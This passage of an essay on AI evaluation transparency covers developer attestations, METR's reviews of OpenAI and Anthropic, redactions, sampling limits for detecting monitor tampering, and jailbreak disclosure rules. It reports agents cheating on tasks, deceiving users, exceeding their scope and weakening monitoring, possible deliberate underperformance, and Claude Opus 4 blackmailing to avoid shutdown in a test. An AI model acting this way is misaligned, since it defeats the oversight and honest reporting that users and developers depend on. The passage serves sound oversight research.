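Apollo would then have only its right to report the refusal, which is more useful the more specific Apollo can be. The statement "OpenAI declined one of our requests for an attestation" would be almost useless to readers. Apollo would tell them far more by writing "OpenAI declined to attest that no agent had altered its own monitoring, so we cannot support the claim", and it still wouldn't repeat what the engineer said. OpenAI might object that the question itself reveals the conversation. OpenAI could also work out from the question who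 had talked, which would be serious for the engineer.

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by asking for the same list of attestations at the start of every assessment, before it interviews anyone. A refusal doesn't point to a particular employee, and the developer can't say the question came from a confidential conversation. With such a list, OpenAI would have had to choose between refusing a routine request and signing a statement that at least one of its teams knew was false, though this would not have got the engineer's story published.

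### The assurances METR requested for GPT-5

METR used a list of this kind in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025. It had measured what the model could do and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Either result could have been misleading for reasons that METR couldn't see from outside. For example, if OpenAI had trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, even a full review of that reasoning could have missed deliberate underperformance.

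METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. The review of the reasoning had suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it had also caught many cases of cheating. The first conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's word, because it assumes that the reasoning was a fair guide to what the model was doing. The evidence of cheating did not depend on OpenAI's word in the same way, since METR could check the model's solutions.

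The public received less information than METR did. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that the published version left out details and specific language about the checklist, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers need that language to judge the assurances for themselves, because the exact wording can change what a company has promised.

METR's case in the *Frontier Risk Report* that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work relied partly on statements that the four companies had not "intentionally" trained the reasoning to look legible (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A company could truthfully say this and still have trained the reasoning that way by accident, in a training run that the person answering didn't know about. The miscommunications at Anthropic make this a realistic worry.

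Besides considering those statements, METR tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, and used information about the models' architecture. These checks can show that a model needs to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks, but not how the company trained it. METR still needed the company's statements or training records to establish that.

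An attestation records what the company was willing to say formally, and when. This has some value, since a regulator, a later evaluator or a former employee may be able to show that the statement was false. Preparing it may also lead the company to look into something nobody had checked. But an attestation can't prove that the statement is true, and it can't cover anything the company doesn't know. It also goes out of date. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained updated answers to key claims from its risk report questionnaire instead of relying on those from a few months before.

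METR asked Anthropic for similar assurances in the 2025 review. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of the company's claims, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels, which they consider not yet feasible.

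### The 44 incidents and how METR found them

Where a behaviour occurred matters as much as who observed it. It may have been elicited by a test that someone built to provoke it, or it may have appeared in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Tests of ability fall in between, because the setting is artificial but the evaluator is only checking whether the model can do the task.

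The *Frontier Risk Report* included a collection of incidents in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources of the 44 collected so far:

- **18 came from METR's own capability tests** on models that the companies had shared.
- **24 came from public documents**, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
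- **Two came from companies** taking part in the assessment, which shared them anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, which makes its collection of 44 incidents much better evidence than a list of successful provocations. But METR directly observed only the 18 incidents from its own tests. For the other 26, it relied on company accounts, often with very limited detail. Other people tend to omit that distinction when they repeat the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had "documented" 44 incidents, which is true but could leave readers thinking that METR had witnessed them all.

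The incidents from real use show that agents do these things even when nobody is trying to provoke them, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions the companies searched or how many incidents they chose to describe. Anthropic's 21 incidents also don't show that its agents behave worse than OpenAI's, because Anthropic may have published more.

METR knows far more about its own tests, where it found over 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. The 18 in the collection were the ones it considered most interesting after a quick review, so they aren't a representative sample of the cheating either. They support a statement such as "agents cheated on difficult tasks although we had not tried to make them". To state a rate, an evaluator would need to count all the runs and all the cheating.

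Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both deception and going beyond the agent's permitted scope, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, but an agent that had succeeded in erasing the evidence would be unlikely to appear in a system card. METR said it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught.

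Elicited behaviour supports a narrower claim. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. If it tried to email the chief executive, for example, they would add a line to the prompt saying he was on a plane. Much of the press coverage did not make this clear.

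A report by the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this type for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. A month earlier, Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, had argued that a deliberately shocking demonstration was a good way to teach people about the risk. Both arguments have merit. One successful provocation is enough to refute a claim that a model would never blackmail anyone, and it gives the developer a case for testing its safeguards. But it doesn't show how many users will encounter the behaviour, and METR put little weight on such demonstrations when it assessed whether agents would attempt harmful actions. An evaluator who publishes one should describe the scenario and report the number of runs and how many versions it tried before one worked.

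### What it means to find nothing

Evaluators often have to report that they looked for something and didn't find it. Suppose an evaluator picks 1,000 transcripts at random from 10 million and finds no case of an agent disabling its monitor. If the true rate is p, the chance that the sample contains no such case is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So the evaluator can rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

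By a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three", if a random sample contains no cases, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the sample size. In this example the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so there may still be up to 30,000 cases among the 10 million even though the evaluator found none.

This assumes that the evaluator recognises every case it reads. If it would miss half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 cases. The risk of missing cases is greatest with models that have learned to hide what they're doing. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Its reason for reassurance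 seems weaker to me than its reason for worry.

 Catching a careless model says little about whether the same monitors would catch a careful one.

The calculation also fails if the developer chose the sample. If 10 million transcripts include 30,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing none, so finding none is evidence that cases are rarer than that. But if the developer picks the 1,000, it can make sure they contain no cases, and the remaining transcripts could still contain any number.

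A developer's selection of transcripts can hide evidence of harm even if the developer is honest. It might leave out transcripts that its security team is still investigating, or runs that ended abnormally, which are where an agent that had attacked its monitor would most likely turn up. If every case is in the material the developer held back, the evaluator won't find any by reading more of the selected transcripts, even 100,000 of them.

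Sometimes the developer supplies a pool of transcripts and the evaluator samples from it at random. The 0.3% limit then applies only to that pool. If there are 200,000 transcripts in it, the evaluator can say that the pool probably contains no more than 600 cases, but can't say anything about the other 9.8 million transcripts.

The measured rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on which transcripts are examined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. The rate was 1.9% of 4,990 sessions in the SWE-chat collection and 0.0% of 3,671 in a set of Transluce transcripts. An evaluator who had only the Transluce set would calculate an upper limit of about 0.1%, which might be correct for those transcripts but would be far too low for the SWE-chat sessions.

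It is better for the evaluator to get a complete list of transcript numbers, choose 1,000 at random and ask for those. If the developer can't or won't supply 20 of them, the evaluator should report the gap, because if all 20 showed harm, they alone would make the rate 2%. The evaluator still has to trust that the list is complete, but may be able to check it against other records, such as computing logs.

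Evaluators should tell readers how hard they looked. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) wrote of its own tests that it had done "an initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. These qualifications show readers that the search was preliminary and that the answer may change. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported "no confirmed instances" of four models sabotaging safety research in tests. They also disclosed that two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so readers need to know about the refusals to interpret the result.

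The hardest claim of this kind is that subversion "was never attempted" during internal deployment, as Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) words it. Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make this claim, but sampling can't realistically support the word "never". If exactly one of 10 million transcripts contained an attempt, an evaluator would have to read 9.5 million of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of coming across it, and would then have to recognise it.

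## Deciding what to leave out, and telling readers that it is missing

An evaluator that has established a finding may still have good reason to leave out some of the evidence. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for "selective disclosure" in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The institute says evaluators should be open by default and at least explain what a test was for, how they ran it, which model they tested, how uncertain the result is and what conflicts of interest they have. But it says they should withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, make a system less safe or spoil the test.

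The institute also wants evaluators to decide separately what to disclose to each audience. For example, a developer needs the full method behind a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, to fix the problem. A government institute may have a good reason to see the method too, but the public needs only a general description. An evaluator can therefore withhold details from the public and still share them with others outside the company.

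All of these grounds protect the public or the quality of the test. The institute doesn't list a developer's commercial interests among them, but evaluators who work inside companies often withhold information to protect those interests because their contracts require it. Readers should examine those omissions more closely, since the company that asks for them benefits from them.

### Reasons to withhold evidence

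Instructions for attackers are the easiest omission to justify, though it can be hard to say where the instructions begin. Suppose a model will write working malware if the user first claims to be a teacher marking an exam. The exact prompt should stay private, and even the word "teacher" would help attackers. But "the safeguards failed" is too vague, because readers can't tell whether the attack took an expert a month or a novice ten minutes. The evaluator could leave out the pretext and report how long the attack took, how skilled the tester was and how often it worked. ISED calls for this kind of care about what readers could infer from a published detail.

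An unfixed flaw is usually a reason to delay publication until the developer fixes it. The decision is harder when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. If a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the web pages it reads, waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, while customers go on letting the model read their email. The evaluator should warn customers about the danger but withhold the wording of the hidden instructions that work best.

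Personal data can be hard to remove even when a report names nobody. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, criticised Anthropic's description of a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Readers might reasonably want to know what the five do at Anthropic and what their colleagues said to them, but in a group of 16 a job title could identify someone. METR used only numbers to make its criticism. An evaluator that wanted to take it further could interview all five and publish one combined account.

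The developer can't consent to publication on behalf of a third party. If a transcript shows an agent using a customer's password to copy the customer's files, the password and the files are the customer's secrets. The evaluator can describe the break-in without naming the customer, but this is harder when the customer's identity affects how serious the harm was. Writing "a hospital" may tell readers enough to understand the danger, but it doesn't protect the customer if the rest of the report makes it obvious which hospital it was.

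Evaluators also keep test questions private because developers train new models on public text. A model that has seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Some evaluators add a "canary string", a unique code that helps people detect whether a model was trained on a document, and METR put one at the end of its March review. ISED proposes withholding part of each test and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. Evaluators disagree about how much to withhold. A developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones, so the institute thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the problem substantially.

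Readers cannot settle a dispute over a test result if the questions are secret. For example, a developer whose model fails 40 of 50 questions might reply that the questions were badly written. The evaluator could publish a few of the questions and stop using them, explain how it wrote and checked the rest, and let another evaluator inspect the full set.

### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Evaluators can also legitimately leave out trade secrets. An evaluator that published a company's training methods would give away expensive research, and other developers would then have good reason to refuse it access.

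Embarrassment to the developer isn't a reason to leave out a finding, because the public needs outside evaluators mostly for the findings that a developer would rather not publish. If developers could remove bad news, readers would have to assume that every favourable report had been cleaned up. This would also hurt honest developers, because readers would give little weight to their good results.

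A developer can honestly describe almost any bad news as "commercially sensitive", because evidence that a product is dangerous may drive away customers or lower the company's share price. A clause like Apollo's, which rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, helps only if the evaluator can recognise such a redaction when the developer gives another reason for it.

An evaluator can test a developer's claim that a result is a trade secret by asking whether the developer would publish a more flattering one. A developer that would gladly announce that its filter had removed 99% of dangerous documents from the training data can't plausibly call the figure a trade secret when it turns out to be 60%. The evaluator can also ask what a competitor could do with the information. A competitor could copy the filter's design but could do little with the percentage, so the evaluator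 should offer to remove the design and insist on keeping the percentage.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it can be to judge a real omission. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

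METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, and nothing in these accounts shows that the company chose it to avoid embarrassment. But it is hard to see how a competitor could have used an admission that the figure might be above two. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty without revealing its methods.

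### What readers can infer from an omission

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model deliberately failed a biology test in 30 of 200 runs, and that one training method probably caused this. The developer asks the evaluator to remove the number and the method. The evaluator might then write, "The model deliberately failed some biology tests." Readers wouldn't know anything was missing, and might assume nobody had counted the failures.

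The evaluator could instead leave a visible gap: "The model deliberately failed in [redacted] of 200 runs." Readers would then know that the evaluator has a figure, but not whether it is three or 190. Many will assume it is high, which may be unfair to the developer.

Describing the omitted material narrows down what it could be. If researchers write, "The developer asked us to remove the failure rate and the name of a training method," readers can judge whether trade secrecy is a believable reason for each omission, and a regulator knows what to ask for. Sato gave a description of this kind for METR's GPT-5 report after a reader asked about the redactions. METR had removed details of OpenAI's written assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. The list took three lines and revealed nothing obviously confidential.

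Finally, the evaluator can state whether the missing material affects its conclusion. If it says it would have reached the same conclusion without a withheld failure rate, readers can largely ignore the gap. If that rate is its main reason for thinking the model unsafe, readers have to decide how much to trust the evaluator.

METR has used a standard sentence to tell readers whether important information is missing. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful, but it doesn't cover redacted facts that made no difference to METR's conclusions, and a customer or a lawyer might care a great deal about those facts.

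Readers can infer something from a report that mentions no redactions only if they know the evaluator was allowed to mention them. If the evaluator always marks redactions and the report shows none, there probably weren't any. But some contracts prevent the evaluator from mentioning redactions, and then their absence from the report isn't evidence either way.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

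Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR had seen evidence that the public hadn't, so it could tell readers how much they were missing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against its developer's wishes and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted texts and asked it to comment publicly on four things:

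- the general extent and nature of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether they mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR called the redactions relatively small, but didn't give a number. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons, and thought that publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be more confident that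 the company hadn't quietly changed the text elsewhere.

METR did recommend that Anthropic summarize some of the information it had removed, which was used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and two other models, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power, and some details about Opus 4.1. According to METR, the redactions on this subject were the only ones whose content was material to its assessment. Readers didn't get the estimate, but they learned that METR was relying on it. Elsewhere in the review, METR disclosed that it couldn't verify the estimates directly, which is just as important for deciding how much to trust the conclusion.

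METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing anything incriminating, and that Anthropic's tests could miss this. The danger would be greater if training had pressured the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR told readers that training had done this to a limited extent, citing Anthropic's non-public answers to a questionnaire. It published the questions but not the answers. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

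The March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 described the redactions more exactly. There were five, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found the four intellectual property labels broadly appropriate, but noted that one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. It would have added "operational security" to the safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself.

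METR was right to comment on the labels, even though it had no serious objection to the redactions. "Intellectual property" suggests a method or design that a rival could copy, while "commercially sensitive" is a wider category that can include bad news. Only someone who has read the redacted passage can tell the public that a company called something intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

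METR also kept criticisms in its review after Anthropic had answered them privately, and marked them "Issue resolved by private correspondence". For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection. Readers can see from the label that METR was satisfied by an explanation that isn't in the public report.

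Private information didn't always make METR more confident. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic also said the model was probably worse at this than reported. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

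METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major reservations. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had offered very little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

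METR (2026) published its reviews of both the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report, so readers can see that METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms after Anthropic revised the text. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have thought the first version was better than it was.

Anthropic could redact METR's review as well as its own report. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor, and told readers that the change didn't affect any major conclusion. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, a right METR wants to remove from future agreements. But Anthropic let METR announce that the review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed it, outsiders could at least have asked what had happened to it.

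The third review, published in May 2026, shows most clearly why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research and development. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but the section relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the model. METR had seen some of this evidence through its other work with Anthropic, but it didn't review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

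METR also found an error in the summary of the survey, where Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence Anthropic presented. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any important field of research.

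Redactions mark only what a company removed from text it had already written, so they don't help readers spot a table that the company never put in the report, or a survey answer that it miscounted before writing the summary. An evaluator who comments on omissions should therefore also cover the evidence behind the summaries, as METR partly did by checking the survey.

### The OpenAI summary

CNA reported that METR and Redwood had no comparable right to discuss what was left out of the public summary of their 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system.

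Readers of Anthropic's sabotage report could count five gaps and find METR's opinion of them. But readers of the OpenAI summary can't tell whether a subject is missing because OpenAI removed it or because the evaluators had no room for it. The evaluators disclosed the terms, so readers can at least see that OpenAI may have removed material even though no redactions are marked.

There can be good reasons to keep a long security report private. A list of its section headings, each marked "published", "summarised" or "withheld", would still have helped readers. The evaluators could have left out any heading that revealed a weakness and said how many they had omitted.

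### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In its assessment at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating the company's own research, but the best evidence was also some of the company's most valuable information. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than it has over the work of METR's embedded team. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended substantially on the redacted material.

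METR put this information at the top of the report. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the company made extensive redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. A later table lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected, but said that the table or the text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

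The report refers to unreleased models by names such as "Model 2" and "Model 3". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR explained that Anthropic had given it these codenames and that it understood the real internal ones to be different. Readers lose almost nothing from this substitution, and because METR disclosed it, they won't be misled if another name turns up later.

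The redactions weakened some conclusions more than others. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It published a separate calculation from benchmark scores, which gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference to newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Outsiders can't test those models, but they can see that the two estimates are fairly close.

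Readers have much less evidence about whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detail, and it wasn't confident in its current view. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore can't examine the evidence that changed METR's mind.

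Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. This makes the redactions a greater loss to the public, because other experts might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. If a record has only one reasonable reading, the public loses little by having a competent evaluator read it on their behalf. METR acknowledged that it had not achieved "evidence transparency" and that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

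Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

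This is a good argument for withholding methods, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold information that would help people judge the danger without showing competitors how to move faster, such as a rough account of which possible bottlenecks METR examined and how confident it was about each. Anthropic could also show the unredacted evidence to a second group of experts, perhaps at a government institute, and let them publish whether they agreed with METR. That would give the public another opinion on the ambiguous evidence without giving competitors the methods.

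## Choosing whom to tell first and when to publish

Suppose evaluators working inside an AI developer find that its coding agent, already on sale, sometimes copies customers' passwords into files that anyone on the internet can read. They have to decide whom to tell first.

Researchers usually tell the developer first, because it can switch the feature off and search its logs for affected customers. Other companies come next, since some will have built the same agent into their own products and rival developers may sell agents with the same fault. Customers need to be told so that they can change their passwords. A government body can question the developer and sometimes force it to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work in AI safety research, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut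 down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Telling the wider public can help when a developer has ignored everyone else, because buyers, journalists and legislators can put pressure on it.

This order can change with the answers to four questions:

- **Is the harm continuing?** If the agent is still leaking passwords, the evaluators should tell the developer that day and not save the finding for their report. If the developer fixed the fault last spring, they have time to finish their analysis.
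- **Who can stop it?** The developer can repair the agent, but thieves may already have copied the passwords, so customers need a warning even after the repair.
- **Would publication help an attacker?** Here it would, because thieves would go looking for the files. The developer should have a few days to take them down before the evaluators publish anything.
- **Is the developer acting?** If it switches off the feature that afternoon and writes to its customers, the evaluators can reasonably wait some weeks to publish the details. If it doesn't reply, they should move on to the next recipient quickly.

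### Deadlines in software security

Security researchers have long faced the same choice. Many practise coordinated disclosure: they first tell whoever can fix a flaw, then publish once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports of software flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories.

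The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a company 90 days from notification to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix's release, which gives users time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway.

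A company that can promise a fix within 14 days after the 90-day deadline may get a grace period, and the two sides can always agree to publish earlier. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the company gets only seven days. The deadline is shorter because users are already being harmed and need to know, even though publication could attract more attackers.

Google Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A 90-day deadline seems to have worked much better. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 by the deadline and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a fix. It has extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, once to 216 days for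 Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processors from several manufacturers.

Project Zero compiled these figures itself, and it acknowledges that some companies have prioritized its reports over those from researchers who set no deadline. A small nonprofit that depends on a developer for access may not get such a quick response.

If a company declines to fix a flaw, the team's policy is to publish the details along with its own assessment of the company's response, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by calling the report invalid. Willis (2025) announced a further step, which the team has been trialling since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the company, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. AI evaluators could easily do the same. A developer would find it harder to suppress a finding if the public knew that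 it existed and when to expect it.

### Where the software rules fit AI badly

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws, and the usual disclosure process works well for them. The security firm Zenity found a way for an attacker to plant an invisible agent in a victim's account and control it by email. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity told OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

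A jailbreak may have no complete fix. Google says that repairing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a deadline would still help by pushing developers to adopt those methods.

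Project Zero's argument for publishing unfixed flaws doesn't apply to jailbreaks. The team thinks its reports help attackers very little, because turning one into a working attack takes a lot of skill and further work. A jailbreak may be a piece of text that anybody can paste into a chat window, so when the deadline passes, the evaluator should publish only a general description of the jailbreak and the developer's response.

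One flaw may also affect many developers' models. At a Stanford workshop in 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said it wasn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

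Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. This rule makes sense when one company can fix the problem. But when five developers must each fix their own model, the evaluator should tell all five on the same day and give them the same deadline. Companies that only use the models can wait for a general warning unless they can do something to protect people in the meantime.

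The software rules fit worst when the problem is the developer's own conduct. Suppose a developer has told the public that it tested a model for sabotage, and the evaluator discovers that the developer skipped most of the tests. No attacker can use this information, and the developer could correct its statement in an afternoon. A 90-day delay would give it three more months to sell the model on a false claim. The developer should still get a chance to point out mistakes, but a week is probably enough. METR gave the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* about that long. The evaluator should also take the finding to somebody other than the manager who made the claim.

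### Flaw reports and safe harbours

In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard way for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A researcher would fill in an "AI Flaw Report", identifying the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policies it violates. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also state how often it appears, since a model may give a dangerous answer only once in a thousand attempts. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and, where necessary, to government agencies. The center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time, so developers would no longer control the timetable.

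Some researchers want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test systems in good faith and follow the rules for reporting. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue, for example under US laws against hacking and against breaking copyright protections. Under a technical one, it promises not to suspend the accounts of vetted researchers. Researchers need both because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a suspended account ends the research even if nobody sues.

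Developers have adopted only parts of these proposals. When Klyman and colleagues studied seven companies, none offered full protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, and Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that participants promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties do. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

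Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026 only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers required a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

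Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks is much better. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risks does.

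Longpre and colleagues have since built a tool, FLARE-AI, that turns a researcher's answers into a standard report for several recipients. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its design, but according to the survey, all three still use their own forms. The tool was a demonstration when it came out in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

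Embedded assessors would gain less from these measures than independent researchers, because they already have permission to test the models and know whom to call. Their contracts are usually the obstacle, and a promise not to sue people for testing a product doesn't release an evaluator from a confidentiality clause it has signed.

### Two government examples

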